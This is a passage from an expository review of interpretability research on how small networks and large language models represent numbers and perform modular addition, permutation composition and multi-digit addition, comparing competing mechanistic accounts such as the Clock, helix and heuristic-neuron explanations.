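Zhong and colleagues used two measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, to separate Clocks from Pizzas. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the two kinds of network without attention score near opposite ends of both measures, while standard transformers have widely varying scores in between. They conclude that the measures mainly reflect whether a neuron's two waves have equal angles.

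The two transformers still differ on average. By the same distance statistic, they are 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity and 0.21 apart in distance irrelevance. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the two transformers are very close under all metrics. Zhong's measures seem to capture a real difference of degree, but they do not divide networks into two distinct kinds.

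This may also explain a result from Sager and colleagues, whose networks received the two numbers side by side. Their checks suggested that the networks used angle addition rather than the Pizza algorithm. A network with a torus would also appear to use angle addition, because its response depends little on the distance between the inputs.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc and the torus as versions of one solution, because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs gives the disc. But the addition discards information, since pairs of opposite numbers that are different points on the torus all end up at the centre of the disc.

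### The same dispute over permutations

Researchers have also disagreed about networks that learn to combine permutations, or rearrangements. Five cards in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. The network receives two rearrangements and has to predict the single one that matches their combined effect. Unlike in addition, the order of the inputs matters. Both tasks use what mathematicians call a group, a set whose members combine by a fixed rule and in which every member has a member that undoes it.

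Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for all groups. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix to every member of a group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined member:

1. Convert the inputs *a* and *b* into matrices *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*).
2. Multiply them to get *ρ*(*ab*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply by the matrix that undoes *c* and add up the diagonal of the result. This total is largest when *c = ab*.

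For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2 cos(*w*(*a + b − c*)), so the Clock is a special case. Other groups have more complicated matrices, built from a limited set of irreducible representations that correspond to the frequencies in modular addition. The group of five-card permutations has six of these besides the trivial one, with matrices from 1 × 1 to 6 × 6.

In the main network studied, two of the six representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. These were the "sign" representation, which records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the "standard" representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. Removing the standard part of *ρ*(*ab*) from the neurons' output raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

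Networks trained on seven groups all seemed to follow this algorithm, but which representations they used depended on the random starting weights. Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern weak universality. They were also wrong to expect that networks would favour smaller matrices. Many networks learned 5 × 5 representations, and they learned the standard one more often than another of the same size.

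Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup for permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some subgroup. Except for the sign of the permutation, they found no evidence that the embeddings store matrices or that the neurons multiply them.

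One type of neuron tests whether the two permutations together move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves that card to some place *i*, and the second moves the card in some place *j* to place 1, so the card from place 5 ends up in place 1 only if *i = j*. The neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on *i*, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on *j*, so the two values cancel exactly when the places match. If the neuron is active, the card does *not* end up in place 1. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect the other mismatches. Twenty-five tests of this kind, one for each pair of places, identify every permutation.

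If this is right, the network needs only each total's distance from zero, so an absolute value should work better than ReLU. Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with an absolute value in 128 trained networks, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100%, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Swapping the two inputs' embeddings cut accuracy to 1%. They argue that matrix multiplication does not predict the improvement from the absolute value, and that cosets can explain most of the evidence for matrix multiplication. For example, the logits match the matrix formula because the network in effect counts how many cosets the true answer and a candidate share.

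### An account that fits both sets of findings

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Both had missed a small set of points that the matrices move onto one another. For four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, which each permutation rearranges just as it rearranges the cards. For five cards, the standard representation has five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space.

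Take two of these points, *b* and *b′*, and a fixed vector *v*. For inputs *x* and *y*, a neuron computes

ReLU(*b*ᵀ*ρ*(*x*)*v* − *v*ᵀ*ρ*(*y*)*b′*)

and adds an amount proportional to −*b*ᵀ*ρ*(*z*)*b′* to the logit of each answer *z*. The full circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of points. In effect, the neurons subtract penalties from the candidates. For the correct answer, the largest penalties would come from exactly those neurons that are silent, so its logit stays highest.

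Each neuron uses a single number from a matrix, which explains why Chughtai's team found traces of representations. That number depends only on where the permutation sends one of the points, so it takes five values, one for each of Stander's cosets. The network never has to multiply the two matrices in full. The account also explains why networks learn one 4 × 4 representation more often than the other. The smallest set of points has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a full circuit takes 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

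Wu and colleagues tested the account by using it to prove minimum accuracies for 100 networks trained on permutations of five cards. They could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. A similar proof based on cosets alone could not guarantee more than 0% for any network. This is weak evidence against the coset account, because the proof had to assume the worst case for everything the account doesn't specify.

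For about half of the networks, the new account gave no guarantee either. Many of these networks lacked some of the 25 pairs or used different vectors *v* for different pairs. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only the other half. They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method as described, and the effects were in the same direction as before. Different results from Stander's interventions could have counted against the coset account, but the results he got do not strongly support it.

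Later theory supports part of this picture. He, Wang and colleagues proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) that each neuron in an idealised network settles on a single irreducible representation, whatever the group. The part of that representation the neuron keeps also has the simplest possible matrix form, as in Wu's formula. The proof assumes that neurons square their inputs and that the network trains on every possible pair, so it does not cover how networks generalise. For groups in which order does not matter, such as modular addition, each neuron settles on the representation that is strongest in it at the start. This would explain why networks with different starting weights learn different frequencies. In general, though, researchers still find out which representations a network uses only after training it, according to *Math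 for AI safety* (2026).

### When do two networks have the same algorithm?

Computer scientists have no agreed test for whether two programs use the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no single way of grouping programs captures what it means to be the same algorithm. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes. A strict definition treats every program as its own algorithm, while a loose one treats all programs that perform the same operation as one algorithm. Under the loose definition, quicksort and mergesort, two standard ways of sorting a list, would be the same algorithm.

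McCracken and colleagues use a fairly loose definition of an algorithm. They compare their account to graph search, a general procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. In their view, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one procedure. They place the shared solution at the top of Marr's three levels, which describes the problem being solved, rather than at the middle level, which describes the algorithm. Their universal algorithm is therefore compatible with Zhong's claim that networks follow different steps, even if the steps Zhong described for the Clock were mostly wrong.

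The right level of detail for describing a network's algorithm depends on what someone wants to predict. Knowing that a network adds with waves at five frequencies is enough to predict that removing one frequency will hurt its performance. Predicting the sums for which the correct answer will have the smallest lead over wrong ones also requires knowing whether the neurons form a disc or a torus. Other differences show up only at the level of individual neurons. Sager's networks all added with waves, but those that used nearly all their neurons were less impaired when the researchers deleted some at random, while those that relied on fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast.

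## How do language models represent numbers?

Small networks that add numbers using a circle are trained only on sums that wrap around. Language models learn from ordinary text, in which 99 + 1 is 100 rather than 0, so a circle seems the wrong shape for their numbers. It is more natural to expect them to place numbers along a line by size, which would let a model add 12 to 30 by moving 12 steps along it.

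Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) tested this guess on two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They trained linear probes to read the logarithm of a number from the residual stream. The readings correlated closely with the true values, but in every layer fewer than half came within 1% of the right number. Shifting Mistral's activations along the probe's direction made its answer larger up to 73% of the time. The model therefore uses some information about size, but readings this rough would be too imprecise for exact addition.

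*Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) found that language models represent numbers along a line with close to logarithmic spacing, so 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found the same spacing and concluded that a number's size affects its representation much more than its digits do. But every number above 15 in that study's set of 26 ended in zero, so a pattern that repeats every ten numbers would hardly have shown up.

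### Reading the digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) started from the mistakes models make. When the right answer to a long sum is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. A model that represented numbers as imprecise positions on a number line would usually miss by a small amount instead.

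Researchers trained a separate probe for each digit to map the model's activations to a point on a circle, with the ten digits evenly spaced around it so that 9 is next to 0. Together, these probes got every digit right for about 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed each number as a whole on a single circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time. The result is more surprising for Llama because its tokenizer turns every number up to 999 into a single token, so nothing in the token for 375 shows that the number contains a 7.

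To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change 375 to 325. The model gave the exact intended answer in only 10–15% of cases, though about half of its answers were close. A similar edit along a line worked less than 1% of the time. The digit circles clearly affect the output, but the model may also store the number in other ways, or copy it elsewhere before the layer they edited.

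Embeddings can also encode a number's whole value, but researchers had searched for it with probes that assumed the wrong form, as with Othello-GPT. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) used a probe that combines waves of many periods. The probe identified exact values from the embeddings of most models tested with nearly perfect accuracy, including numbers it had not seen in training. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to numbers in ordinary sentences, where similar probes were more than 90% accurate in most of the layers and models tested.

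### Rough size and exact remainders

Fourier features are waves, sines and cosines that repeat after a fixed number of steps, called the period. Zhou, Fu and colleagues studied what they contribute to an answer in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers, on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of new sums right. Then they converted each layer's output into logits.

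For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", some layers favoured numbers near the answer, 108, while others favoured numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a small number such as 2. MLP layer 33, for instance, raised the logits of even numbers. The strongest short-period waves in the logits repeated about every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers.

Zhou and colleagues then filtered waves out of the layers' outputs. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

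| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods (about 10 or less) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right units digit. Without short waves in the attention layers, they were off by less than 6. The MLP layers therefore mainly estimate the size of the answer, and the attention layers mainly use remainders to narrow it down. But removing short waves from both kinds of layer did far more damage than removing them from the attention layers alone, so the MLP layers must supply some of the remainders too.

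The short waves came from pretraining, the initial training on general text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on sums alone, it developed no such waves, reached only 94.4% accuracy and was often off by one. A smaller network, GPT-2-small, reached 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% when they gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model and kept them fixed. They also found the waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, two language models they had not fine-tuned.

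### From a line and circles to a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) combined the linear and circular representations in one formula. They ran GPT-J on the whole numbers up to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the residual stream after the first layer. The spectrum had clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, though the peak at 2 disappeared when they included one more number, so they relied on later tests to confirm it. For numbers below 100, the activations' position along their direction of greatest variation also changed nearly linearly with the number. This pattern broke sharply at 100, and the researchers kept to numbers from 0 to 99.

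They added a fourth period, 100, partly because that wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The formula for the activations that represent a number *a* is then

*h(a)* = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

The brackets hold one linear term and a cosine and sine for each period. *C*, a table of numbers fitted to the model's activations, gives each term its own direction and strength. For 37, the linear term is 37, and the point on the circle with period 10 is at 252°, or seven steps of 36°. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share that point. The circle with period 2 has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, because its sine is always zero.

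With a single circle, this formula describes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Counting upward moves the point around the circle while the linear term carries it along an axis, so with a period of 10, the number 17 is one full turn above 7. With four periods, the point moves around four circles at different speeds while advancing along one shared line. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this curve, which does not fit in three dimensions, a generalised helix, or a helix for short.

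### Testing the helix in GPT-J

The researchers used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix. For 52 + 25, for example, they would replace GPT-J's activations at the first number with the values that the helix formula gives for 37, then measure how much the logit for 62 (37 + 25) rose. If the formula leaves out information the model uses, the logit should rise less than it does with the real activations for 37.

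They compared the helix with three other descriptions with nine or nearly nine terms: the circles without the line, a polynomial, and the first nine principal components, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. The table shows the average rise in the best layer for addition and five other tasks.

| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
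|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a + b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| Remainder of *a* on division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve *x − a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the full effect, compared with 73% for the principal components and 37% for the polynomial. The circles did nearly as well without the line, so the repeating terms account for most of the helix's effect. A helix fitted to the same numbers in random order had no effect, which rules out the possibility that nine flexible terms could fit anything. Removing the helix's directions from the activations hurt addition about as much as removing the activations entirely.

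But the helix did worse than the principal components on the last three tasks. The equation is the oddest case, since its answer is just *a*. Principal components can capture any strong pattern, including ones the formula has no term for, so GPT-J probably represents something about numbers that the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark reach the same conclusion and claim only that models use the helix for addition. How models use it to add is more disputed.

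In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) trained small language models with an extra penalty that pulled their number representations toward a helix. In models with 53 million weights, the penalty raised accuracy on new sums, averaged over training, from 18% to 70%. A helix with the numbers in shuffled order made learning worse, and the correctly ordered helix hurt multiplication. The multiplication result matches the weak result for *a* × 1.5 in GPT-J and suggests that the helix suits addition in particular.

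The exact shape is still open to revision. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark, but examined their representations at the equals sign instead of at the input numbers. Whenever the evidence clearly favoured one shape, it was either a torus or a helix whose radius changes with the number. They also tested whether each shape belongs to the quantity itself or is inherited from related quantities. The units digit of an answer, for example, might appear to lie on a circle only because the model represents related digits that way. After removing the related quantities and fitting the shapes again, they classed 81% of the shapes as inherited. Yet editing an inherited shape changed the output about as often as editing any other.

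### Why base 10 periods are useful

Periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit the way people write numbers. The last digit repeats every ten numbers, and whether a number is odd or even, together with its remainder when divided by 5, determines that digit. For example, 37 is odd and leaves a remainder of 2, so it must end in 7.

Short periods also leave more room for error. On a circle with period 10, neighbouring whole numbers are 36° apart, so a model can be off by almost 18° and still identify the digit. With period 100, the gap is only 3.6°. A model can therefore use a long period to estimate a number's size and a short one to find its units digit. If the long period only places a number between 33 and 42, and the units digit is 7, the number must be 37.

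Some models' mistakes fit this account. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small language models on multiplication problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This could happen if the model kept the wave with period 2, which distinguishes odd from even, and lost the others. But the researchers looked only at outputs, and the Llama and Gemma models they tested showed no such pattern.

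### Same waves, different uses

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that finding waves in a model does not mean it has learned something about numbers, even if waves are useful for arithmetic. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including some non-transformers and simple word embeddings that predate large language models. The peaks even appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

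They then trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens and used linear probes to read the units digit from the embeddings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, scored close to 0, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

A peak shows that the *average* embedding differs between, for example, numbers ending in 7 and numbers ending in 8. It doesn't show whether individual numbers stay close to their group's average. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with embeddings that consist of one number:

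*e(n)* = *A* × (units digit of *n*) + *B* × (*n* without its units digit)

Let *A* be 5. If *B* is 0.03, then 7, 17 and 997 get the values 35, 35.03 and 37.97, all below the 40 assigned to 8, and the ten groups are separate. If *B* is 31, then 7 still gets 35 but 17 gets 66, and the value for 7 lies between those for 10 and 11. The groups are now so mixed that a linear probe does barely better than guessing, but their averages are as far apart as before and the peak is just as high.

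A network's design partly determines whether it learns separate groups. Giving the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's raised its score for the units digit from near 0 to 39. The training text also matters. When the researchers replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how common each number was, the transformer's peaks remained but its probe score fell to chance. Swapping in runs of numbers from other documents reduced the score from 85 to 29. Much of the useful structure therefore comes from the words that appear around particular numbers.

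When a network trains only on sums, the tokenizer determines whether it develops clear groups. A tokenizer like Llama 3's splits a nine-digit number into three chunks of three digits. The last chunk of the answer is the sum of the two numbers' last chunks modulo 1,000, so the network had to learn modular addition, and it developed clear groups for 2, 5 and 10. When every number and every answer was a single token, the task didn't require modular addition. The representations then varied from one training run to the next, and the probes found no groups. Training on sums written in base 15 produced groups for 3, 5 and 15 instead.

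These differences seem to affect what a model can learn. When Fu and colleagues trained their models further on long additions, the ordinary transformer improved much faster than the one trained earlier on text with random numbers. But the random numbers also removed everything else a model could learn about numbers from the text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the groups.

Large pretrained models usually group numbers by remainder. In eight models with between 124 million and 671 billion weights, linear probes could recover remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. They could recover remainders on division by 7, which have little to do with written digits, only in the largest model, DeepSeek-V3. Kadlčík and colleagues found hardly any wave pattern in the number embeddings of OLMo 2 32B, even though it got only 0.05% of additions wrong. They examined only its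 embeddings, so later layers could still produce the waves.

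## Do language models add by one procedure or by many small rules?

A model that represents numbers on a line and several circles still has to combine them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models do this with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the logits of answers that fit it. They had set out to test whether models learn a procedure like the school method of adding columns and carrying, or memorise answers from the many sums in their training text, and found that neither explanation was right.

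A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that language models add with a single procedure, a version of the Clock that works on helices. Some neurons fit both accounts, although the two sound incompatible.

### Which parts of the model produce the answer

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models and focused on Llama 3 8B, which got 97% of additions right for numbers up to 300. The prompts were as short as "226 − 68 =". Every number, including the answer, was a single token, so the model had to produce the answer in one step.

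The researchers patched in activations from other prompts, such as "21 + 17 =", to see which components changed the answer. The first MLP layer puts information about each number at that number's position. A few attention heads then copy the numbers and operator to the last position, and six heads are enough for addition. MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer at that position.

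To check that they had found the important parts, the researchers replaced the activations of all other components with averages. They measured

faithfulness = (score with these parts − score with no parts) / (score with the whole model − score with no parts)

where the score is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit. The average over the four arithmetic operations was 0.96, and 1 would mean that the other components add nothing. This is not an accuracy, because the test used only problems the model had solved.

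In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) confirmed the route in a different way. They had Llama 3 8B add three numbers, but let no position receive information about the others before layer 15. Then only the last position could read from the others, for just two layers. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right, so the model doesn't need to add the first two numbers as it reads them and the third one later. For sums of two numbers, the figure was 85%.

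Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough for an arithmetic operation. Across 16 layers, that left about 3,200 neurons to explain for each operation.

### How weak signals add up

The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and checked which answers its output favours. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to remainders, to digit patterns such as a 6 in the tens place, or to two equal inputs.

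A program then compared each neuron with a list of such rules. If a rule covered 500 problems, for example, the program took the 500 problems on which the neuron was most active, or contributed most to the right answer. It assigned the rule to the neuron if at least 60% of those problems fit the rule. The program assigned at least one rule to 91% of the 3,200 neurons.

The table shows how such rules could produce 158, the answer to 226 − 68. The first rule belongs to neuron 12439, and the other three are made-up examples of the same kinds of rule.

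| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Between 130 and 160 | Even | Leaves 3 when divided by 5 | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 168 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 138 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 157 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |

Each rule fits many numbers, but 158 is the only one that fits all four. If every rule adds a little to the logits of the numbers it fits, 158 gets the highest logit without borrowing between columns or a stored answer. In the real model, the rules contribute unequal amounts. Some neurons respond to only one of the two inputs, and these often pass information to later layers instead of raising the logits of particular answers.

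### What happens when researchers remove the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested the account with two kinds of ablation. In the first, they switched off all the neurons for one rule and compared problems that fit the rule with problems that do not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems that fit, and by less on the others. The model still solved about two-thirds of the problems that fit, partly because other rules also support the right answer and partly because neurons don't always respond when their rule applies.

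In the second test, they took one problem at a time and removed neurons for several of the rules that fit it. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The labels therefore predict which neurons the model relies on to solve a given problem. That doesn't show that the neurons work independently, because a single procedure would also fail without the parts it uses for that problem.

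The model's errors seem to come from weak support for the right answer. The researchers had expected that the model might get a problem wrong because too few rules fit it, but when they compared 50 problems it had solved with 50 it had not, they found that more heuristic neurons fitted the unsolved ones. Together, these neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less than they did in the solved problems.

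The researchers found no sign that Pythia's rules had replaced an earlier method, whereas in the small networks that grokked modular addition, one solution displaced another. They examined Pythia at intervals from training step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. At each point, the neurons that already followed their final rules supplied an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution.

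### A clock that works on helices

Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on GPT-J, which got 80.5% of sums right for numbers up to 99. They propose that it adds in four steps:

1. It represents *a* and *b* as points on a helix, each at its own position in the text.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both representations to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the point for *a + b*.
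4. MLP layers 19 to 27 convert that point into logits.

Interventions support much of this. Twenty of the 448 attention heads produced 84% of the effect of patching all of them. The researchers sorted these heads by whether they copied the inputs, wrote out the sum, or did both. When the researchers replaced each head's output with the helix that matched its role, the 20 heads kept almost 80% of their effect.

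They also replaced the activations at the last position with a helix fitted to *a + b*. At some layers, the helix's nine terms preserved more of the model's behaviour than the 27 directions in which the activations vary most. The outputs of layers 14 to 18 increasingly resembled this helix and affected the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, more of the outputs' effect was directly on the logits.

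About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough for it to solve 80% of the problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each of these 4,587 neurons as a sum of linear terms and waves in *a*, *b* and *a + b*, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the real inputs with these fitted values preserved about 75% of the performance. Neurons in the earlier layers depended mainly on *a* and *b*, and those in the later layers on *a + b*.

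These experiments show what the components represent and roughly where the sum appears, but not how layers 14 to 18 turn two helices into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the layers use the trigonometric identities behind the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate this calculation. This is a serious gap because the Pizza algorithm also produces waves in *a + b*, and a large set of rules could too. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses together.

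The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, even though it was the most accurate of the three models, with 98% of sums right. The helix for *a + b* had less effect in this model. The researchers suspect that it uses other algorithms because it has a different type of MLP layer, in which each neuron multiplies two signals.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" gives better evidence for why a model would use circles. A straight line fitted GPT-J's representations of the numbers up to 99 almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). But adding positions along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

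### Can one neuron fit both accounts?

Suppose a neuron's activation is a wave in *a + b* with period 5. It peaks whenever the sum leaves a particular remainder on division by 5, so Nikankin's program could label it as a remainder rule. The same goes for the other periods:

| Period of the wave in *a + b* | Rule it resembles |
|---|---|
| 2 | The result is even (or odd) |
| 5 | The result leaves a certain remainder on division by 5 |
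| 10 | The result ends in a certain digit |
| 100 | The result lies in a certain range, such as 40 to 70 or 140 to 170 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that a neuron that responds to a wave of one period often raises and lowers the logits of possible answers with the same period. Such a neuron can be both a heuristic and the last step of a Clock.

The labels suggest that the rules are only part of the mechanism. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied Nikankin's method to important addition neurons in Llama 3 8B. For ordinary sums, about 79% of the labels concern the result, and the rest concern one or both of the inputs. But a neuron can't respond to the result's last digit unless the neuron itself or an earlier layer has combined the two numbers. Calling the neuron a heuristic doesn't explain how the numbers are combined, and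 a Clock is one possible explanation.

Nikankin and colleagues describe the rules as combining in no particular order, whereas the Clock algorithm works in stages. However, the four addition neurons they show for Llama 3 8B weakly suggest stages, since the two in layers 16 and 17 respond to the separate inputs and the two in layer 31 respond to the result. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same division among far more neurons in GPT-J.

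However, some rules do not fit the helix. One subtraction neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to results that are multiples of 8, but the helix has no period of 8. Nikankin's list of remainder rules also includes divisors such as 7 and 13, although the researchers dropped 12 and 14 because no neuron matched them. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of these Llama neurons look different from the ones they found in GPT-J.

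The most detailed evidence for each account comes from a different model. GPT-J's periodic neurons fit both accounts, while Llama 3 8B probably uses additional rules. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a study of how models compare measurements, also notes that one model can use both heuristics and exact computation.

### Separate neurons for separate digits

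Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found something closer to the school method. They looked for neurons whose activations distinguish between different calculations in one column, such as 7 + 1 and 1 + 2 in the units. The units, tens and hundreds each had their own group of neurons, with little overlap.

They then swapped the activations of one group between problems. For example, in 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If that group controls only the last digit, the answer should become 573. The table shows how often a swap produced exactly the intended answer.

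| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |

Many swaps failed, but those that changed the answer mostly changed the intended digit. The groups were much larger than Nikankin's sets of 200 neurons. Together they contained about 60% of the neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B.

None of these problems involved carrying, so the researchers tried a swap that should introduce a carry. They again started from 347 + 231 = 578, but took the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries a 1. If the units group also passed on the carry, the answer would become 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more, so the carry must come mainly from somewhere else. These models seem to work on the columns in parallel and handle carries separately, unlike a child using the school method.

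Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Nikankin's heuristics may be parts of these digit groups. They looked at the 20 neurons per layer that best distinguished the calculations in each column. A neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group, and one that responds to even results was in the units group. This was a small check by eye, and some agreement was inevitable, because a neuron that responds to results in the 900s must be sensitive to the hundreds digit.

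Someone adding in columns would know the units carry first and the complete sum last, so the order in which information appears in a model is another way to test for the school method. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained linear probes on each layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The sum and the carries in the units, tens and hundreds were all almost perfectly readable by layer 19, but the sum's separate digits were not reliably readable until about layer 28.

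However, the probe for the sum had an easier task than the probes for digits. It only had to distinguish ten neighbouring answers, such as 500 to 509, while the digit probes had to work across three-digit answers in general. This difference may partly explain why the digits appeared late. Yan also did not test whether the model uses the information the probes found.

### Errors near a carry

Of GPT-J's wrong answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were no more common when the units digits added up to more than 10, as the low answers would be if the model were forgetting to carry. They think the problem lies in the final step, because the strong wave with period 10 in the logits also raises the values for the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer.

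Carrying is harder for models that write one digit per token, because they start from the left and must determine whether a column will receive a carry before they write the digits to its right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers.

They define a quantity called the carry potential:

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1,000 + …

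Here *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 5 + 1 = 6.

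Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with random noise and then rounds the estimate down. If so, errors should cluster where Φ is close to a whole number. They found this pattern in answers with a digit off by one, and their formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. The formula fit best when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. At that level, a model would wrongly carry about 34% of the time when Φ is 0.98, but only about 0.1% of the time when it is 0.85.

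Another test also suggested that the model's errors came mainly from the carry. The researchers used probes to read the column sum and the carry from the last layer, then combined them to correct the model's digits. The model got 86.3% of digits right on its own. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when the researchers supplied the true carry and used the probe only for the column sum, and to 90.5% when they supplied the true column sum and used the probe only for the carry.

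Their steering experiment adds less evidence. They pushed last-layer activations from the average for one digit toward the average for the next, which changed the output. Activations near the boundary needed a smaller push. But a change this close to the output would probably have that effect however the model had computed the carry. The study describes the last layer well but does not identify the components that estimate Φ.

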